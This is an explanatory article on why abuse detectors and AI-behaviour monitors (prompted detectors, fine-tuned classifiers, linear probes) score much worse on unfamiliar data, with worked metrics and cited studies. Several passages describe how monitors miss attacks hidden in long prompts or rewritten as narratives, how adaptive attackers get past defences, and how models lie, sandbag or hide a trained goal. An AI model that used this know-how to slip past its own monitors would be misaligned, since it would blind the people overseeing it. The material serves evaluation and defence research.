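# How abuse detectors fail on new data, and what that implies for monitors of AI behaviour

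## Background: abuse detectors, AI monitors and what it means to transfer

An abuse detector is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be hate speech, harassment or other online abuse. Nearly all are built by supervised learning, in which people label thousands of posts as abusive or harmless and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with the labels. Around 2016 the typical classifier counted short runs of characters and weighted the counts. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) describes the method that replaced it, which is to take BERT, a language model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, and train it further on the labelled posts.

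Similarly, a monitor reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and flags suspected misbehaviour, such as a lie to the user or a request for help with a cyberattack.

Transfer is how well a detector trained on some data works on data from a different source, period or category. Researchers usually train a detector on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This in-distribution test does not measure transfer, because the test examples share their origin and their labellers with the training examples. A cross-dataset test uses a dataset that was not used in training. Yin and Zubiaga report that every type of model they reviewed did significantly worse on such tests.

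### How researchers build abuse datasets

Abuse is rare, so a random sample of posts contains little of it. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put the share of abusive tweets between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the label. If the prevalence (the share of all cases that are truly abusive) is 1%, a researcher who wants 1,000 abusive posts has to pay for labels on about 100,000. Researchers therefore look where abuse is likely, by searching for keywords or collecting posts from chosen accounts, and then have crowdworkers or experts label the posts. Yin and Zubiaga found that every existing social media dataset of hate speech or offensive content was built using some focused search of this kind.

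Studies of transfer often reuse the same few datasets. One comes from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for slurs and for terms that tended to attract abuse, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants drew sexist remarks. They labelled 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither, and an outside annotator reviewed the labels. Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets.

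Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from an online lexicon of hate terms. Crowdworkers sorted 24,802 of these tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and labelled only 5% as hate speech. Founta and colleagues used a sample closer to ordinary Twitter traffic. They drew 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random and chose the rest for strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word.

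Two related datasets come from Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 115,737 comments from discussion pages, some at random and some from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment. Jigsaw, the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, also released comments for a public competition. Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* page lists 159,571 training and 63,978 test comments from the competition, with six labels, including "toxic" and "identity hate".

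*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) introduced HatEval, a dataset for a competition on detecting hate against women and immigrants. Its 19,600 English and Spanish tweets came from keyword searches, the histories of known haters and the accounts of likely victims. Crowd workers and two experts voted on how to label each tweet.

### Three kinds of AI monitor

A prompted detector is a language model instructed in words to judge a case, without training on labelled examples of the task. Its input is text, either a user's request or a transcript of what the monitored model wrote. The wording of the question affects how well it detects. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that, at every model size, detection was better when models were asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when they were asked whether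 they had just lied themselves. Prompted detectors are also expensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving each request.

A fine-tuned detector also reads text, but its developers have trained its weights further on labelled examples. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, on about 5,000 transcripts at a time. Each transcript ended in a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model learned to answer with a single letter. Abuse researchers train BERT in much the same way, so their results are most directly relevant to this kind of monitor.

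A probe does not take text as its input at all. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. In the linear version, training finds one weight for each number in the list. With w for the weights and x₁ to xₙ for the activations of a text n tokens long, the score is

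score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe takes a weighted sum of the monitored model's activations at each token and averages these sums over the whole text. The model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) argues for looking inside a model because its text may contain no evidence of deception. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it replied to a physics question, and to deny having any such goal. When a text-only monitor questioned the model, its denials were convincing unless the monitor supplied a password. Linear probes can also fail, because they can extract only what the model represents linearly and may learn to detect some other property that accompanied the lies in the training set. The team favours probes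 but concedes that a prompted language model may be a better detector on unfamiliar data because of its broad knowledge.

The source of the training examples also matters for trained detectors. On-policy data come from the monitored model itself, while off-policy data come from people or other models.

### Four changes that can defeat a detector

The inputs can change while the behaviour stays the same. Abusive users respell slurs to get past filters, or use code words. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as ordinary words that can carry a hateful meaning. A detector has no basis for recognising a disguise that was absent from its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that longer prompts can cause a similar problem for AI monitors. They trained probes on short requests and tested them on cyberattack requests inserted into very long prompts full of code. A linear probe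 that averages over tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. The formula above suggests why. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 ask for the attack, they carry only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

The meaning of the label can also change between datasets. Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, a tweet is offensive if it uses a sexist or racial slur. Davidson and colleagues told their crowdworkers that an offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. A tweet quoting a rap lyric that contains a slur can therefore be a positive example in the older dataset and a negative one in the newer, and no detector can agree with both. Work on AI has the same problem with "lie" and "deception", because a model can deceive by concealing information without stating anything false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes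 for truth, lies and deception, and observes that probes their developers presented as deception probes had often, in effect, been trained on examples of lying. Such a probe could work as trained and still miss a model that misleads by omission.

Prevalence is the easiest change to overlook, because it can shift without any single case looking different. In Wulczyn and colleagues' data, 0.9% of the random comments were personal attacks, against 16.9% of the comments from blocked users. Basile and colleagues deliberately raised the share of hateful tweets from about 10% of those they had annotated to about 42%. AI test sets are often just as far from ordinary use. Hopkins and colleagues trained and tested on data in which half the examples were lies, although one large model, Qwen3-235B, lied only 20% of the time even in scenarios they had designed to provoke lying. The cases a monitor looks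 for are much rarer still in real traffic. Kramár and colleagues, who were preparing a monitor for Google's users, chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Lastly, new data can contain a category of misbehaviour that was rare or absent in the training data. Davidson and colleagues' classifier did well on the common forms of hate in their tweets, particularly anti-black racism and homophobia, but misclassified an anti-Chinese tweet that demanded mass deportation. Hopkins and colleagues found that AI lie detectors trained on other kinds of lie were nearly useless against sandbagging, in which a model denies an ability it has or underperforms on purpose. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises a more worrying version of the problem. Researchers mostly validate lie detectors on models that they have prompted to lie, and success there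 may not carry over to the dangerous case, in which a capable model acquired a hidden objective in training and lies to protect it.

In practice, these changes happen together. HatEval covers different topics from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, defines hate differently and has a higher share of positive cases (42% against 32%). If a detector trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scores lower on HatEval, we can't tell from the score which change caused the drop.

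Detectors also face adversaries who adapt to them. Tests on fixed datasets do not measure this, because the examples never change in response to the detector. Kramár and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a test set in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack request as a narrative. Their selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, against 9% of plain ones. But that set allows one attempt per request, and a real attacker can try again after a refusal. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The monitored model can also be the adversary, if its training rewards outputs that a monitor lets through. The FAR.AI team treat the robustness of text-based monitors under that pressure as an open question, and argue that it would be harder for a model to learn to hide information from a probe through ordinary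 training.

### The measures, on ten scored cases

Suppose a detector has scored ten messages, of which three are abusive:

| Message | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Abusive? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The threshold is the score above which the detector raises a flag. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags only message A. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1 out of 1. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 1 out of 3. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 0 out of 7.

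F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.50 for the abusive class and 0.88 for the harmless class, where precision is 7/9 and recall is 7/7. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.69. Equal weighting matters when one class is small. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hate speech class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61.

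Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that two different formulas are called macro F1. The one not used here averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the ten messages it gives 0.76 instead of 0.69. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5, and the formulas can rank the same classifiers differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds the other formula in many published evaluations, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which formula each one uses.

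Two other measures depend only on the ranking, not on the threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Three abusive and seven harmless messages make 21 pairs, and the detector ranks 20 of them correctly (the exception is D, which scores below C), so the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the mean of the precision at each abusive message, counting down from the highest score. Here the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B and 3/4 at D, so the average is 0.92. A random detector's average precision is about equal to the prevalence, here 0.3.

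So the ranking is very good, and yet at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses two abusive messages out of three. Lowering the threshold repairs this without any retraining:

| Threshold | Flags | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A detector can fail in this way on new data when its scores are all lower than in training but the threshold stays the same. It can also rank examples poorly, which changing the threshold cannot fix. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a case with signs of both problems. A paired version of AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that researchers had instructed two models to tell, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies the models told spontaneously. At the deployed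 threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper does not present this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

Prevalence affects some measures but not others. If we replace each harmless message with ten copies, 3 of the 73 messages are abusive. AUROC stays at 0.95, and recall and the false positive rate at the 0.35 threshold don't change. But precision at that threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.23, and average precision drops from 0.92 to 0.74. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) includes a simulation with a larger gap, where AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32.

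*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the view, held by some researchers, that average precision is as a general rule the better measure for rare events, and points out that AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any prevalence. This is an advantage when studying transfer, since average precision would differ between two test sets of different prevalence even if the detector ranked equally well on both. Staffing a review queue, however, requires knowing precision at the prevalence of real traffic, which AUROC does not provide. A detector can also get a misleadingly high AUROC by luck. When *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) simulated pure guessing, the scores centred on 0.5, but a single run could reach about 0.75.

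## Holding out whole datasets in the test

A high score on any of these measures means little if the test examples are too similar to the training examples. A random split, which assigns examples to training or testing by chance, puts the same authors, search terms and labellers in both sets, and sometimes nearly the same sentences.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input to hijack it. On a random split, the detector classified every test prompt correctly. When its developers withheld three types of attack from training and tested mostly on those, accuracy was 75.5%. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts in the random split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

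Even without shared templates, the style of a dataset can give away the label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each of their probes on one dataset of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of test, so a high score did not require detecting harm. One probe with an accuracy of 99.4% on its own two datasets went on to miss every request in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that it had not seen in training. (HarmBench has no harmless requests, so this is recall at a single threshold. We can't tell from it how well the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.)

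### How to run a leave-one-dataset-out test

Testing on a dataset that contributed nothing to training removes these advantages. Doing so for every available dataset in turn keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky choice. Suppose there are K datasets, D₁ to D_K. Let f₋ᵢ be the detector trained on all of them except Dᵢ, and let M be a measure such as recall or AUROC. The result for dataset i is

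LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

and the gap for that dataset is its in-distribution score minus LODOᵢ. In practice the test has five steps:

1. Convert the labels of every dataset to the same two classes, such as abusive and harmless.
2. Delete duplicates and near-duplicates that occur in more than one dataset, and merge datasets that share a source.
3. Set Dᵢ aside. Choose the features, the model settings and the threshold using only the other datasets.
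4. Score Dᵢ once, at that threshold. Record recall and the false positive rate, and also AUROC if Dᵢ contains both classes.
5. Repeat for every dataset, and put each result next to the in-distribution score for the same dataset.

The way labels are converted can change the result a great deal. In *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) converted the labels of ten datasets by merging all kinds of hate into one class and dropping posts with ambiguous labels such as "abusive". Half the tweets in their version of Davidson and colleagues' dataset are hateful. If we keep all the tweets, 6% are positive when the merely offensive ones count as harmless, and 83% are when both the hateful and the offensive ones count as abusive. Researchers have published transfer results using each of the last two conversions.

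Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise evaluations of prompt-injection detectors that tune the threshold separately for each test dataset, which nobody can do for traffic that has not arrived yet. They used one threshold for all 16 of their public benchmarks, choosing the one with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. As a control, they also trained a detector on random labels. It should do no better than chance, so a higher score would be a sign that information about the test labels had leaked into training.

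### Abuse detectors on each other's datasets

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt published hate speech detectors and tested each one on the others' datasets. The datasets were Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Davidson and colleagues' tweets (with offensive tweets counted as harmless) and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. The detectors ranged from logistic regression on character sequences to neural networks.

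The detectors trained on tweets had a macro-F1 of 0.70 to 0.83 on their own test data. On the other Twitter datasets, the detectors trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets or on the refugee tweets scored 31 to 55 points lower (a point is 0.01). The detector trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets lost about 20 points, but it also had the lowest score on its own test data. Yin and Zubiaga summarise the loss as more than 30 points, which doesn't cover this smaller drop.

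Three of the neural networks had a macro-F1 of only 0.11 to 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments. About 12% of those comments are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.10, and one that flagged nothing would score 0.47, much higher than the networks. It helps to work out these two trivial scores before reading a table of macro-F1 results.

The type of model made little difference. When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained four architectures on each dataset, the best and worst scored within 7 points of each other on every dataset. They concluded that the data and labelling criteria matter more than the architecture.

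They also ran five detectors on tweets that Davidson and colleagues' crowdworkers had labelled as offensive but not hateful. Four of the detectors called 60% to 77% of these tweets hateful. The fifth correctly classified 89% of them as not hateful, but only because its vocabulary was small. On average, more than 40% of the words in a tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and unknown words had been associated with harmless tweets in its training data.

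Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the exercise with BERT. They counted offensive tweets as abusive, and added OLID, a dataset of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not. These are their macro-F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson and colleagues | Tested on Founta and colleagues | Tested on OLID |
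|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Along the rows, a detector typically loses between 2 and 35 points when it moves to another dataset (Yin and Zubiaga give the range as 2 to 30). The exception is the OLID detector, which gains 14 points on Founta and colleagues' tweets because those tweets are easier to classify. It still scores 2 points below the detector trained on them. Comparisons down the columns are fairer, because they hold the difficulty of the test constant. They show detectors scoring 2 to 41 points below the one trained on the test dataset.

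Some of the good transfer arises because the datasets share vocabulary. Swamy and colleagues searched Founta and colleagues' tweets for the terms that had been used to collect OLID, and found about 6,600 matches. Missing data explains some of the bad transfer. Twitter had removed so many posts that only 17 of Waseem and Hovy's 1,972 racist tweets were still available, so the detector in the top row had learned about abuse almost entirely from sexist tweets. Losses were smaller in this study than in Gröndahl and colleagues', but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to BERT, because Gröndahl and colleagues had treated offensive tweets as harmless.

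### Three faults behind a score of 0.93

By 2018, two detectors had reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 or more on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reproduced both scores from the published code and then worked out what had produced them.

Badjatiya and colleagues built their detector in two stages. A neural network learned a list of numbers for each word from the labelled tweets, and decision trees then classified each tweet by the average of its words' numbers. They held back test tweets only in the second stage, so the numbers reflected the test tweets' labels. When Arango and colleagues used only training tweets in both stages, macro-F1 dropped from 0.931 to 0.731.

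Agrawal and Awekar had put three copies of each hateful tweet into the dataset to make up for the shortage of hate, and had split the data afterwards. Copies of the same tweet therefore landed on both sides of the split. With 15% of the data in the test part, Arango and colleagues calculate that this happens to 38% of hateful tweets:

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

They take 38% as the recall of a detector that only memorises the hateful training tweets, but the true figure is far higher. Each hateful tweet appears three times, and 15% of the data is in the test part. For a copy in the test part, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training part is therefore 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, so memorising alone would have given nearly perfect recall. When the tweets were copied after the split, and only in the training part, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796.

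The remaining fault was in the dataset, where two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets. A detector could therefore score well by recognising their writing styles. Arango and colleagues split the data again so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 fell to 0.439 for Badjatiya and colleagues' detector, which now found 15% of the hateful tweets, and to 0.349 for Agrawal and Awekar's, which found 4%. The scores were probably also low because a dataset dominated by two people contains few varieties of hate to learn from.

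Arango and colleagues then trained both detectors on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval. The detectors had macro-F1 scores of 0.475 and 0.472, which are 26 and 32 points below their corrected scores, although the corrected scores average three classes (racist, sexist and neither) and the HatEval scores average two.

To reduce the concentration of authors, they kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset under the same limit. The new training set had 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before. The results on HatEval were as follows:

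| Detector | Training data | Macro-F1 | F1, hateful class | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | original | 0.475 | 0.211 | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Badjatiya and colleagues | authors limited | 0.516 | 0.528 | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | original | 0.472 | 0.216 | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | authors limited | 0.541 | 0.623 | 87.3% | 67.5% |

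The rise in F1 on the hateful class, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence that the distribution of authors matters, is weaker evidence than it looks. With the new training set, both detectors flagged most hateful tweets and most non-hateful ones. For Badjatiya and colleagues' detector, recall rose by 52 points and the false positive rate by 53, as we would expect from lowering the threshold on a detector that ranks tweets barely better than chance. Agrawal and Awekar's detector did improve, since its recall rose by 13 points more than its false positive rate. But the new training set also came partly from another source and had a higher share of hateful tweets (42% against 32%), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the author distribution.

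A less noticed result from the same paper is more useful for designing tests. When the new training set was split so that no author appeared on both sides, the two detectors scored a macro-F1 of 0.784 and 0.758 on the held-out part. On HatEval they scored 0.516 and 0.541, which is directly comparable because both tests use two classes. Splitting by author removed one source of leakage, but the in-distribution test still overstated performance on HatEval by 27 and 22 points.

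AI datasets can be concentrated in a similar way. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The prompts in one published set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector could have passed the original test by recognising that one request, so the researchers replaced the set with 850 different requests.

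### Probes for malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind on AI monitors. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections, in which the attack sits in an email or other material that the model processes for a user. The harmless prompts include ordinary questions and emails from the company Enron. Two of the datasets used the same password-guarding set-up, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

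The detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the last token of the user's message. In five-fold cross-validation (splitting all the data at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four), its AUROC was 0.996. With whole datasets held out, it was 0.912. Fomin found a similar gap with three other models: 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All three had AUROCs above 0.99 in cross-validation. The true gaps for these models may be somewhat larger, because Fomin chose which layer to probe by its score in the held-out test.

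Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy one dataset at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy, other examples from it in training | Accuracy, whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
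| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (instruction override) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, so small gaps like deepset's may reflect sampling differences, but these are unlikely to explain the large gaps. Large gaps also occur on harmless data. When Enron was held out, the probe flagged 17.4% of its emails. A company that deployed such a monitor on its own email could face a similar rate of false alarms, even if cross-validation had shown no sign of the problem.

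The held-out results are also hard to predict from the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. Results also don't carry over from one monitored model to another. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in software tools' output, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

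#### Does the probe recognise the dataset?

Fomin suspected that the probes relied on signs of where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so identifying one of those as the source of a prompt is enough to determine its label. To test whether the activations contain that information, Fomin trained a classifier to name each prompt's source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Accuracy was 96.6% with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a very large number of features, few of them active at once and each ideally corresponding to one concept.

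These features also allowed Fomin to look for shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label within a dataset but have no lasting connection with attacks. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is the smallest ratio over all datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ )

A retention near 1 means that no single dataset accounts for the feature's weight. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and found 14 shortcuts (28%) among the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama-3.1-8B. Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so comparing frequencies alone would not have identified them as shortcuts. The share of shortcuts was 44%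 for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama the share rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts explain the gap.

#### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin then tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The last column gives the change in the overall held-out score, in points:

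| Remedy | What it does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | trains against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | gives examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | does the same more gently | −0.5 |
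| Category weighting | balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | balances malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Shortcut removal (on Gemma-3-27B) | sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to making up an 8-point gap. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and adversarial training in particular gave unstable results across runs, so a better-tuned version might do more.

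Subspace projection is the most instructive failure. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points), so the loss came from the particular directions that projection removes. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset appears to also help detect attacks. If so, no method can delete the first and keep the second intact. Fomin says the evidence is consistent with such an overlap but does not prove it.

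#### Prompted and ready-made detectors

A prompted detector has no training set, but it can still miss many attacks or flag many harmless prompts. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge about 10,000 prompts, using four wordings of the instruction. With a plain request to classify the prompt, the model caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. A wording that named indirect injection raised recall to 23.5%, and three worked examples raised it to 46%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of the injections but also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, including 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The probe caught 68% of the injections at a false positive rate of 3.4%.

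Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a current large model may be less sensitive to wording. Even so, a developer who tries several wordings on a dataset and keeps the best has fitted the detector to that dataset, and needs to test it on a different one.

Two fine-tuned prompt injection detectors, both free to download, made opposite errors on Fomin's data. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts, but it missed 92% of indirect injections and every plain harmful request, although such requests are not injections. Deepset's detector caught nearly all attacks of every kind, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

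### Choices that change the result

If two datasets were built the same way, holding out only one of them removes little from training, and the score will be too optimistic. For example, Fomin's probe caught 71% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when one was held out and the other stayed in training, but 45% when every dataset of harmful requests was held out. A sensible rule is to treat datasets as one if they share a template, a set of authors, a system prompt or a list of search terms. Fomin also recommends checking how distinct the datasets are by training a classifier to identify which dataset an example came from. Even distinct datasets can be a poor guide to deployment if none of them resembles the real traffic, and the score may then be too high or too low.

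Harmless data must be held out as well. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that trick a model into revealing its developer's hidden instructions. The paper reports an average recall of 99.98% and no false positives when each family of attacks was left out of training in turn. But the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. A detector that had merely learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would score just as well, but would flag most of what real users write.

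A dataset with only one class, such as malicious prompts, has no AUROC of its own, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank malicious prompts above harmless ones. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all 17 rounds and computed one AUROC. Pooling compares malicious prompts scored by one version of the probe with harmless prompts scored by another, whose scores may be scaled differently.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that pooling scores across rounds can make a detector look worse than it is. Holding out positive examples lowers the share of positives in the training data, and a classifier trained on fewer positives tends to give lower scores. Holding out negatives has the opposite effect, so the pooled scores are biased downwards for positives and upwards for negatives. In the paper's tests on random data, where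 AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when one example was held out at a time. The proposed solution is to drop training examples of the class opposite to the held-out example, so that the class balance is the same in every round.

Holding out a whole dataset changes the malicious share of the training set, which can bias the detector. In Fomin's data, that share is about 41% when Mosscap is held out and 52% when a large harmless dataset is held out. Fomin's probe gives the two classes equal total weight in each round, which should cancel most of the bias. Without this weighting, an evaluator could mistake the bias for a failure to transfer.

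Averages can also hide a gap. The probe is nearly perfect on several of Fomin's harmless datasets whether they are held out or not, which pulls the overall gap towards zero. On five datasets that contain both classes, the average gap in accuracy is 12.5 points. Adding a sixth, BIPIA, raises it to 41.1, but 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so it behaves almost like a single-class dataset. For someone choosing a monitor, the results for each dataset are more informative than any of these averages, and the worst results deserve the most attention. A bad result may be partly due to the threshold, since the best threshold in Fomin's tests ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

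The test requires K rounds of training. Each round takes minutes for a linear probe but can be prohibitively expensive for a large fine-tuned detector. Holding out groups of related datasets requires fewer rounds and is also a stricter test. Developers who use the results to choose a layer, a model or a training method should keep at least one further dataset aside until every choice is final.

Like other tests on fixed datasets, this one does not measure how well a detector works against attackers who adapt to it. Fomin says that a small gap does not guarantee safety against such attackers, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each.

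## Holding out whole kinds of misbehaviour

When an evaluator holds out one dataset, the training data often still contain the same behaviour from other sources. Fomin's probe, for example, could learn about plain harmful requests from HarmBench before being tested on AdvBench, so only the wording and the authors were new. Holding out a whole category is a harder test, because no training example shows the behaviour. The detector can succeed only through something the new category shares with the old ones, and training may not have required it to learn that. False statements about facts and deliberate underperformance may share little except an intention to mislead.

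An evaluator can't collect examples of misbehaviour that nobody has foreseen, but can remove a known category from training and treat it as unknown. The procedure is the same as in the leave-one-dataset-out test, except that the evaluator holds out a category Cⱼ instead of a dataset. Because Cⱼ contains only misbehaviour, the test also needs Hⱼ, a set of harmless examples collected in the same way.

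Holding out a category requires removing its examples, Cⱼ, from every training dataset, including examples that also belong to another category. If the held-out category is hate against religions, for instance, a post attacking Muslim women has to be removed. The harmless posts on the same topic, Hⱼ, have to be removed too. If only the hateful posts are removed, the detector can learn that religious words are a sign of harmlessness, and it may then do worse than a detector that was never trained on the topic.

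The result means little without the score of a detector whose training included Cⱼ, because some categories are hard for every detector. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports on eight language models that were prompted to detect hate speech, so no category was held out of training. Each did best on hate against LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and worst on hate against women or Black people.

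### Hate against different targets

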